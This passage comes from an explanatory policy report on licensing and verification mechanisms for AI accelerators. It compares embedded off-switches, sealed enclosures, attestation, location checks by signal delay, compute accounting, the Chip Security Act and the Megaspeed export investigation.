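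Nonces remove this limit, so the issuer can make licences as short as communications allow. However, the number of messages can grow very large. *Embedded Off-Switches* would put thousands of small "security blocks" on each chip, mainly to resist tampering. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, and needs its own licences. With 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block each day, 100,000 chips would need 200 million licences a day, or about 2,300 a second. The data would still be manageable, since one round of nonces for the whole cluster would take up 1.6 gigabytes.

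Nobody has settled on how long a licence should be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists the size of a licence as an open research question, along with how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Stop or slow down?

In Petrie's firmware design, a chip without a licence does no computing. In the 2025 design, security blocks would prevent an unlicensed chip from producing correct results by withholding an essential step, such as addition or the routing of data.

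Under RAND's milder scheme, according to Ansari, chips would fall to 1 per cent of their normal computing performance when a licence expired. For frontier training, this is almost as effective as shutting the chips off, because a run that takes 100,000 H100s about five months would take them about 40 years.

A slowdown is easier than a shutdown on an authorised user whose renewal arrives late. The operator could still save its work, test the machines and perhaps keep a small service running. But a custodian with 100,000 H100s slowed to 1 per cent of normal speed could do as much arithmetic as with 1,000 working normally, which is more than the 758 at which the US rule on rented chips starts to apply. It could still train smaller models or run finished ones.

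A vendor could also restrict only part of the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* gives the example of throttling memory transfers while leaving other functions alone. Slowing only the links between chips would hamper large training runs more than jobs that fit on a single accelerator. But a partial restriction would require the vendor to predict which resource frontier training will depend on over the chip's life, a problem that stopping the whole chip avoids.

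### Licences that companies already sell

Supporters of chip licensing often point to Intel On Demand, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* cites as a licensing system already in commercial use. Intel offered it on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, which are general-purpose server chips. It covered extra features, including circuits that speed up data analysis and data transfer. Customers could pay once to activate a feature, either at the factory or after purchase, or pay for metered use.

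Intel appears to have dropped the programme. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support it. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature, and suggests that Intel probably ended the programme because it was unpopular. The evidence for the closure is indirect. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* credits the news site Phoronix with the discovery and says that Intel had largely stopped discussing the programme in public. It is unclear whether Intel still sells activations for the older processors. Ansari's review, published five months after Intel archived the code, still describes the product as commercially viable.

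Intel On Demand showed that a vendor could ship hardware with functions locked and unlock them later with a licence. It was a loose precedent, because a one-time activation never needs renewal and a customer that bought no extras still had a working processor.

Nvidia has a closer equivalent in its software for virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can share one physical chip. Each virtual machine needs a licence from a licence server. According to Nvidia, a machine that starts without one has full use of the chip for 20 minutes, and then its computing performance drops to an idle level. A licensed machine that loses contact with the server begins to slow down after seven days by default, about the length of Petrie's example licence. Full performance returns as soon as the machine gets a valid licence. Nvidia also lets customers install licence files on machines with no network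 connection.

These licences work on the H100, one of the chips the governance proposals cover. But they are enforced by software, and only on virtual machines, so an owner can avoid the check by running the chip directly. Nvidia uses the licences to collect fees from business customers, most of whom have little reason to attack the system. A regulator would need the check to withstand attacks by a custodian that may gain a great deal from breaking it.

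### Has anyone built one?

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a vendor could produce a firmware proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. The vendor could start deploying the firmware within a year, on new chips and on ones it had already sold. A version with stronger hardware protection would follow in two to four years and use the same licence files. CNAS had also suggested starting with firmware, on chips already due for export to places with a high risk of smuggling.

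Petrie based the estimates on the features of existing chips. Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 describes signed firmware and protection against reinstalling old versions, and Petrie inferred from this that the chip also has secure permanent memory. The amount of that memory still free was unknown. Petrie also thought the change would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, since those had to distinguish one kind of work from another. Petrie had no access to the chips' internal designs and called the development times a rough estimate.

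The year ended in the spring of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari was more optimistic about licensing built on the security features of existing commercial chips, which would take engineering effort but no fundamental research. Petrie's firmware version fits that description fairly well. The ratings rely on published work, so a vendor could have a private prototype or have announced one since.

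Outside researchers can do little to test Petrie's timetable, because secure boot prevents them from loading a licence check onto an H100 without Nvidia's help. They could build one on a programmable chip to test the procedure, but this would not show how much spare memory an H100 has or whether its firmware can reliably stop the chip.

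## How well does a licence check resist tampering by the chip's holder?

A licence check has to work on a machine controlled by the custodian it restricts, whereas a cloud company closes an account on its own machines. The custodian can open the server, keep visitors out, try again after each failure, and ruin hundreds of chips while learning how to unlock the rest.

Chip security has mostly aimed to protect a chip's user from outsiders, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which reports on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. Under a licence scheme, the user is the likely attacker. The paper calls for new tests of the parts that a licence check would reuse, such as protected memory and counters, because engineers designed them to resist other attackers. Much of the research on tamper protection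 also concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts.

The tools for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper, and chipmakers need similar tools to find faults in their own products. Smaller circuits make it harder for an attacker to find the target, but also harder for an auditor to spot a saboteur's hidden flaw.

How much protection a licence check needs depends on who holds the chip. CNAS (2024) distinguished three settings. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a *covertly adversarial* setting, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an *openly adversarial* setting, they spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

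### Where a licence check can fail

| Weakness | What the attacker gains | How far one success spreads | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | A chip that skips the check | Possibly to every chip of that model, if the cause is a shared flaw | Signed firmware, prompt updates |
| Physical modification | A chip whose check or meter no longer works | One chip at a time | Many separate checks, sealed enclosures, inspections |
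| Extracted secrets | False statements in a chip's name, or forged licences in designs where chip and issuer share a secret | One chip, unless several hold the same secret | No secrets on the chip, or different ones on each |
| Stolen signing keys | Valid licences on demand | Every chip that accepts the key | Guarded storage, several signers, different keys for different batches |

For licensing, the third column matters most. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to break into only one device, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out, but someone evading a licence may have to unlock thousands or millions, because a few unlocked accelerators are not enough for frontier training.

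Better chips would not protect against stolen signing keys, because the issuer keeps those keys elsewhere. They also would not protect against theft of the vendor's firmware key, because a chip would accept any firmware with a valid vendor signature, even if that firmware left out the licence check.

Petrie's 2024 firmware scheme puts one check on each chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie concedes that such schemes could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on a single point of failure. Two stronger designs try to fix this, one by adding more checks and the other by sealing the chip in a box.

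### Thousands of checks on one chip

An embedded off-switch has thousands of security blocks, each with its own nonce generator, signature checker and allowance. When its allowance runs out, the block stops doing its small but necessary part of the chip's work.

Attackers of computer systems usually have the advantage of needing to succeed only once. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, because an attacker has to defeat them one after another without damaging the working circuits beside them.

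The blocks take up little space. Most of each one is the signature checker, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000:

40,000 transistors × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5 per cent

A simple model shows how repeating the blocks could help. Suppose an attacker has probability *p* of disabling any one block without harming the chip, the attempts are independent, and the chip is useless until all *n* blocks are disabled. The chance of unlocking the chip is then *pⁿ*.

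| Success rate per block | Chance of unlocking a chip with 1,000 blocks | With 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

If an attacker had to disable all 10,000 blocks on a chip and failed once in a thousand attempts, they would ruin about 22,000 chips for each one unlocked. The attacker's real odds may be better, since Petrie also writes of having to disable only a majority of the blocks.

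The model also fails if the blocks share a weakness. A fault in the circuit would be present in all ten thousand copies, and every copy would accept a licence signed with a stolen key. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, some using a permanent counter instead of random nonces and others using signature methods that a quantum computer could not break.

Other designs would use no cryptography. In one version, a block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block selects at random. If the chip uses about 100 licences in five years, it exposes at most 5,000 bits, or half of the secret. Someone who had recorded all of those bits would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next licence. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations, and trying them all at one guess a second would take about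 a year.

Ansari doubts that Petrie's figure of 40,000 transistors per block is enough. In smart cards and payment terminals, protection against electrical faults and leaked secrets takes area, power and design effort that the figure leaves out. The main design has no secret to leak, because a block that checks signatures stores only a public key, but it still needs protection against electrical faults. Even if this protection made every block four times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2 per cent of an H100, so the extra design work may be a bigger obstacle than the area.

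Chip designers would have to fit the blocks around circuits that already have tight timing limits. Auditors would have to confirm that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks. A mistake in the blocks could also lock out a customer with a valid licence.

### A sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead to protect the space around the chip with an enclosure called a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which holds one or more accelerators and a small *guarantee processor*. All data and instructions travelling between the accelerator and the outside world pass through this processor, which can check licences, enforce more complicated rules and sign statements about what the accelerator has done.

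When sensors in the enclosure detect an attempt to open it, the device erases its secrets, including its private signing key. Some versions also destroy the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses. The detection system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

A *tamper-evident* enclosure only shows an inspector that someone has opened it. According to *Technical Options*, this is enough for checking what chips have already done. A licence restricts what chips will do next, so the enclosure has to be *tamper-responsive*, disabling the accelerator before an intruder reaches the licence check. It also needs a battery, or the custodian could tamper with it while the power is off.

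Engineers have built such enclosures for decades, mostly around small processors that store cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote *Technical Options* in April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the US government standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still conclude that states can "likely compromise" the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

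AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which must escape through air, liquid or a very thin conducting wall without giving a tamperer a way in.

Chips also break down. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to hardware. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have more than 50 interruptions a day. Technicians could not open an enclosure for repairs without setting off its defences, so operators would have to seal in spare chips or throw away working chips along with broken ones. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but a single breach would expose every chip inside.

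According to the workshop account, false alarms are also a risk. If each enclosure holds one chip and misfires once a century on average, a data centre with 100,000 enclosures would lose 1,000 chips a year, or almost three a day.

The guarantee processor also has drawbacks. Ansari calls it a single point of failure and says nobody has worked out how much it would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take roughly 3 per cent of its computing power, but this leaves out the work of checking rules.

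### Comparing the two designs

| | Embedded off-switches | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The blocks control every useful path through the chip, and no flaw is common to them all | The enclosure detects an intruder in time, and the guarantee processor's software is sound |
| If one part fails | One disabled block leaves thousands of others working | One breached enclosure frees every accelerator in it |
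| If the design has a flaw | The flaw may unlock every chip, unless the blocks differ | The flaw may unlock every device, until the owner installs an update |
| Intended adversary | A covert, non-state project with about $1 billion; an openly hostile state is the "ambitious" case | States, although early versions may be less secure |
| Existing chips | Not suitable, because the blocks are part of the chip | Possible, by adding parts and enclosures later |

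Petrie designed the off-switches to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so the design can tolerate the misuse of a few. FlexHEGs must meet a harder requirement because rival governments would also rely on them for accurate reports about each other's work.

A guarantee processor runs complicated, general-purpose software, which tends to contain more mistakes than a fixed circuit. The processor's makers can fix those mistakes with updates, but a flaw in a security block lasts as long as the chip. A vendor could use both designs, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the extra protections for embedded off-switches.

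### Physical access and confidential computing

Confidential computing is the closest commercial test of these ideas. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. As in a licence scheme, the potential attacker is the party that holds the hardware.

Nvidia introduced the feature for accelerators with the H100. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other accelerators, but the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the encrypted links in multi-accelerator systems. This supersedes Ansari's statement, taken from a 2025 paper, that the technology did not yet support work spread over several GPUs.

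Encryption has not stopped attacks by people with physical access to a machine. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on server memory that requires such access. SecurityWeek reports that it can extract keys from trusted execution environments on Intel and AMD processors. With some of those keys, an attacker can also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protections.

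AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack worked but announces no fix, because the product was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. Research that builds on the technology often leaves physical attacks out of scope too. *PAL*M* (2026), which covers attestation with H100s, is one example.

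The TEE.fail attack went through the server's main processor, so it does not show that a custodian could defeat a licence check in the accelerator's own firmware, which need not trust that processor. But it would threaten a scheme in which the issuer renews licences based on signed reports that depend on the main processor. Blackwell still has this dependence, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which also notes that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. A government that used today's confidential computing for licensing would therefore be relying on it to stop a custodian with physical access, an attacker its makers chose not to defend against.

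### How long until a stronger version exists?

In an April 2026 review, Ansari sorted proposals from the 2022 to 2026 research literature into 20 mechanisms and rated each on a four-level scale. The scale is based on *technology readiness levels*, which engineers use to describe how mature a technology is in nine steps.

| Rating | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cutting off cloud customers, inspecting data centres |
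| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Attestation with existing commercial hardware |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | Embedded off-switches, flexHEGs, attestation that resists a state |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear way to build it | Requiring several parties to sign before a training run |

Ansari rated the most advanced public version of each mechanism and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published papers, several by the designs' inventors, and are not based on laboratory tests. They are also broad. *Technical Options* mentions a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, but this is only a small part of a sealed device that can enforce a licence.

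Ansari cites CNAS's estimate that the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to reach wide use, or about five and a half to eight years in total. Petrie and Aarne estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years for flexHEGs built into new chips. They allowed one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier work. The two estimates are similar, but Aarne is an author of both, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

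Both periods start when chip companies begin serious work. If that happened in December 2026, the period Petrie and Aarne estimate would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Accelerators sold in the first one to four years, before the redesigned chips came out, would lack the protection. Ansari adds that the concentration of chipmaking in a few companies would make it practical to require such features, but that this concentration may not last much longer than the development takes.

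Adding enclosures and guarantee processors to existing machines could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could be ready to deploy in two to four years if the parts proved easy to integrate. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They would start with tamper-evident enclosures, using seals and cameras like those inspectors use for nuclear material, and add stronger protection later.

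AI companies have their own reasons to pay for some of this work. The SL5 standard calls for tamper protection on accelerators to stop spies from stealing developers' models. But a developer that installs this protection on its own chips has no reason to attack it, so its experience would provide little evidence of how well the protection resists a hostile custodian.

### Does a state need to succeed only once?

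Supporters of these designs accept that tampering will remain possible. Petrie and Aarne want to make it not worth doing for most actors in most circumstances. Ansari compares the right standard to the International Atomic Energy Agency's, whose inspectors look for evidence that a country has diverted nuclear material. On this view, breaking a licence check should cost companies and criminal groups more than complying with it, and an attack by a state should leave traces.

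The argument works well against a custodian who wants to stay hidden and has to admit inspectors. Suppose it has secretly modified 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they can recognise a modified chip, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

If the custodian modified only ten chips, the inspectors would probably miss them all, but ten chips are too few to matter. Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret, although Volkswagen's emissions fraud involved dozens of employees.

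One objection to licence checks is that a state could spend years defeating the check on one chip and then use the same method on all the others. *Technical Options* treats this as a serious objection. A government that had openly abandoned an agreement could assign thousands of experts to the problem and turn any method they found into a routine process. If the method exploited a software flaw, using it on another chip would take almost no extra work.

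A physical method has to be repeated on every chip. At a day per chip, 100 workstations running day and night would take about two years and nine months to process 100,000 chips. At an hour per chip, they would take six weeks. Ansari considers it economically implausible to edit thousands of chips one by one, even for a state. Petrie and Aarne are less certain, because the answer depends on the equipment, the time per chip and the share of chips that survive, and public evidence does not establish those figures for AI hardware.

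Visibility matters much less once a government stops hiding. It can expel the inspectors, and then nobody learns anything new from broken seals. Inspectors also can't check smuggled chips in an unknown building. In both cases the hardware can only delay the custodian, and how long depends on the same unknown cost per chip. The case for "costly and visible" is therefore good for companies and for secret programmes under inspection, but unproven for a state that openly defies the issuer.

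A state might also sabotage chips during design or manufacture instead of attacking finished ones. Ansari considers this the more serious danger because one hidden weakness could affect an entire production run. Auditors can take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the approved design, but this would not reveal a subtle flaw in the design itself.

Vendors can limit how far a successful tampering method spreads. The workshop account suggests making chips differ from one another, so that a method works on only some of them, and fixing known weaknesses in each new generation, about every two years. An attacker would then have to start again with the new chips, but could keep using older ones already unlocked.

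## How can an issuer check where chips are and what they run?

Before an issuer renews a licence, it needs to know whether the chip is the one it licensed, where the chip is, how much work it has done and what that work was. The evidence gets weaker in that order. Existing chips can prove their identity, and a well-placed server can rule out many false claims about location. It is much harder to find out what a chip computed without making its user reveal trade secrets.

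### Is it the right chip?

Attestation, the chip's signed statement about itself, answers this question. Nvidia offers a commercial version in Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service for data-centre chips. Nvidia describes the process:

1. A program on the server, called the agent, requests measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust.
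3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily, or whenever the customer asks. A pass means the chip is genuine and has a known version of its firmware. An issuer of licences would also put a fresh nonce in each request, so that a custodian couldn't save one good answer and present it again after selling the chip.

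Fleet Intelligence attests only Nvidia's Blackwell and newer chips. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, it monitors the previous generation, which includes the H100, without attestation. This is a limit of the service, not the chip, since Intel's own verification service supports attesting H100s.

Without a signature, the issuer has to rely on what the server's software reports, and that software can make mistakes even when no one has tampered with it. The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* describe a fault, since fixed, that gave several GB200 chips the same serial number.

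### Where is it?

A genuine chip passes attestation anywhere in the world. Satellite navigation can't fill the gap, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The method that Transformer describes combines attestation with a stopwatch. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a request, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

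greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds, the limit depends on the assumed speed:

speed of light: 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

signals in optical fibre: 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

An issuer that distrusts the custodian should use the larger figure, because radio links carry signals at almost the speed of light.

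The custodian can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. A relay near the landmark doesn't help, because the request still has to travel to the real chip and the signature has to come back.

Suppose an issuer has licensed a chip for use in southern Malaysia and checks it from Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Shanghai. A reply after 40 milliseconds is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the chip has moved, because the chip could be in Shanghai or still in southern Malaysia on a congested network.

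Time spent signing the reply also makes the location less precise. If a chip 100 km from the landmark takes 9 milliseconds to sign, its reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, and the issuer can only place it within 1,500 km. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them, but it can still be hard to tell which side of a border the chip is on. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there in under a millisecond to show that it had not crossed the border.

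Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, studied the cost. Transformer gives the institute's figures as less than $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 new landmark servers, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for all the servers. One estimate from the institute is that the system could be ready in as little as six months. Trade bodies, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, called tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical feasibility review first.

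The method has worked in a demonstration on H100s, with landmarks on Google's ordinary cloud servers. This suggests the issuer could rent many of its landmarks instead of building them. A demonstration with cooperative users can't show how often the check would wrongly flag honest customers, or how well it would work against a custodian determined to beat it.

Such a custodian has two main options. It could extract the chip's private key, put the key in a small device in Malaysia and move the chip elsewhere, so location checks depend on tamper resistance. Or it could disconnect the chip. The issuer would then know that the chip had stopped replying, but not where it had gone.

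### What can Fleet Intelligence see?

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had software that could estimate a chip's location from response times. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Nvidia had demonstrated the feature only in private and had not formally confirmed that it could locate a chip. Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data that its agent collects:

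| Subject | Examples of what the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number, unique device number, firmware version |
| Network | Private and public internet addresses |
| Activity | How busy the chip, its memory and its matrix-multiplication circuits are |
| Communication | Data sent to other accelerators and to the host computer |
| Power | Current draw, total energy used |
| Health | Temperatures, memory errors, failed connections |

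The list does not include a measured location, or the user's code, training data or models. A public internet address gives a hint about location, but a customer can disguise it by sending traffic through a server in another country.

The service does sort machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as groups of machines in similar places, such as one data centre or country. But according to Nvidia's *Inventory*, operators choose the zone themselves when they enrol a machine, and the document describes no check that it is correct. Nvidia will also sign an inventory report on request, but a signed report could still contain a false location.

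Nvidia nevertheless presents the service as a way to check location. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes a statement of 30 November 2026 in which Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence at "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export-control office. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that earlier that month Nvidia had made the service a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia.

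TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no date for the wider requirement and did not explain how audits would establish location. Nvidia may plan to add the response-time method that Reuters described. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia also has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

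The service covers more than 100,000 chips, a large number for a product released in May, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has 550,000 accelerators.

Fleet Intelligence can observe a chip but cannot disable it. When Nvidia first announced the software, it said the program provided read-only data and could not change a chip's configuration or operation. It also said its GPUs contain no kill switches. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so outsiders can check what that part of the system does. The customer installs the agent and can remove it, after which the dashboard shows only when the machine last made contact. Nvidia could then refuse to sell that customer more chips, but those already installed would keep working.

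### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Congress is close to requiring location checks. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before anyone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, according to The Lobby News' summary, *Chip Security Act*. The version introduced in May 2025 gave companies 180 days after enactment. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

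The Act allows methods other than response-time checks. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the Act's definition of location verification includes physical checks as well as software. This flexibility weakens the objection that vendors would need two or three years to redesign their chips. It also means a company might comply without giving the government the continuous signed evidence that a licence issuer would want.

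The Act would not make any chip stop working. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in support of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the Act should not be read to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside an approved area. The Action Fund describes the clause as a ban on such features, but the quoted words only keep the Act from requiring them and do not forbid a vendor from building them.

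Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, had suggested in 2025 that chips be prevented from starting without a proper export licence. This would have put a form of offline licensing into US law. The Act includes the tracking but not the enforcement on the chip. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, officials would have to recover it, prosecute the people who moved it or cut off their supply.

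The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The bill is one of the three chip bills awaiting a vote as part of the final defence bill. Eastland reports that on 3 December congressional leaders got consent from the last lawmaker they needed, and that the three bills had changed little.

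### How much work has it done?

A secure meter of the kind that licence designs include would answer this directly. Until one exists, an issuer could make a rough estimate from the data that Fleet Intelligence already collects. The agent records the share of clock cycles in which a chip's *tensor cores*, its circuits for matrix multiplication, are active. Suppose that 10,000 H100s report 40 per cent activity over 30 days:

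10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP a second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^25 FLOP

This figure equals the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The figure is an upper estimate for 16-bit arithmetic, because a tensor core can be active without working at full capacity. With 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can do about twice as many operations in the same time.

A hostile custodian might falsify the readings. Nvidia describes signatures for its firmware check but not for the activity figures, which pass through a server that the custodian controls. The issuer would need a second source, most obviously the building's electricity meter. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s draw more than 12 megawatts when busy, so a custodian would struggle to pass them off as idle if the meter showed that much power use.

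The chips also count the energy they use, and an inspector could compare those counts with the building's meter. But a chip's count resets to zero whenever someone reloads its driver (the software the server uses to control the chip), so the issuer would have to collect readings often.

Even aggregate figures are commercially sensitive. A competitor that saw them could tell when a developer's large training run started and ended and roughly how big it was, and so guess when a new model would appear.

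### What was the work?

Activity data gives some clues about what the chips are running. Weeks of heavy traffic between thousands of chips suggest training, while demand that rises and falls with office hours suggests a service for customers.

Reinforcement learning can blur these patterns. In this kind of training, a model produces many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is inference, so part of a training run looks like serving customers.

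Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a more direct check, in which each chip's firmware would periodically record a short fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a *training transcript*, a record of the data, code, settings and intermediate versions of the model, detailed enough for someone else to repeat the training.

Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer to match each one to a transcript. A fingerprint that matched no transcript would be evidence of a hidden training run. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to check whether one saved version led to the next. Shavit also wanted governments to track chip sales, because the method cannot detect training on chips that inspectors don't know about.

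Repeating even a small part of a frontier run takes a lot of hardware. One per cent of the Grok 4 run is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s two weeks at 40 per cent of peak speed. The repeated calculation may also differ slightly from the original, because chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept, and a dishonest developer could try to stay within that margin.

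The transcript would contain a developer's most valuable secrets, including its training data and methods. Inspectors could do the repeat runs inside the developer's building, but they would have to trust the developer's machines. Sending the transcript to a neutral site would solve that problem, but spies could try to steal it from there.

*Compute accounting* approaches the question from the other side. The operator declares every job, and the issuer checks whether the jobs add up to everything the chips could have done. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its declaration might look like this:

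| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training one large model | 43 |
| Running models for customers | 18 |
| Small experiments | 5 |
| Idle or under repair | 3 |
| Unexplained | 3 |
| **Total** | **72** |

The unexplained hours are 4 per cent of the total, but they equal about 4,200 chips working all month. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would perform 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. Three months at this rate would pass the EU threshold, so a small accounting error at a large site can hide a regulated training run.

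A developer could also hide work by overstating how much chip time its declared jobs used. If the large model needed 35 million chip-hours, declaring 43 million would free 8 million for something else. To catch this, the issuer could time a sample of the declared training and calculate how long the whole job should have taken. The issuer would again need the developer's code, but much less of the training history than a full transcript contains.

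### What each check gives away

The more a check tells the issuer about the work, the more the user has to disclose.

| Check | What the issuer learns | What the user discloses | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which chip it is and what firmware it has | Very little | Location and use |
| Response time | An area that contains the chip | The rough location of a site | The building and the user |
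| Usage meter | How much the chip has done | The size and timing of projects | The purpose of the work |
| Training transcript | How a particular model came about | Data, code and methods | Work on unknown chips |
| Compute accounting | Whether declared jobs fill the available time | A list of all projects | False descriptions, unless the issuer tests samples |

None of these checks can show who benefits from a job. Suppose a Singaporean company rents chips in Malaysia, trains a model and sends the finished weights to a restricted company in China. The chips are genuine, they have not moved, and the company has described the training accurately. The computation would be the same if the model were for a hospital in Singapore. TecnoAndroid, writing about Fleet Intelligence, similarly notes that locating a chip does not establish who is using it. To find out who benefits, the issuer needs contracts,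 payment records and ownership checks, the evidence that the US rule on remote access calls for.

### Megaspeed and the case for visits

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean data-centre company, shows how much checking still depends on people visiting sites. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises a timeline that the US Commerce and Justice departments published on 17 November 2026. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed one of its executives. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

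The timeline shows that officials had suspicions and acted on them, but not that Megaspeed broke the law. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the departments announced no charges against the company.

Journalists have made more specific allegations. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites an October 2025 claim that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. It also cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. Nvidia responded that the Commerce Department had permitted shipments to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

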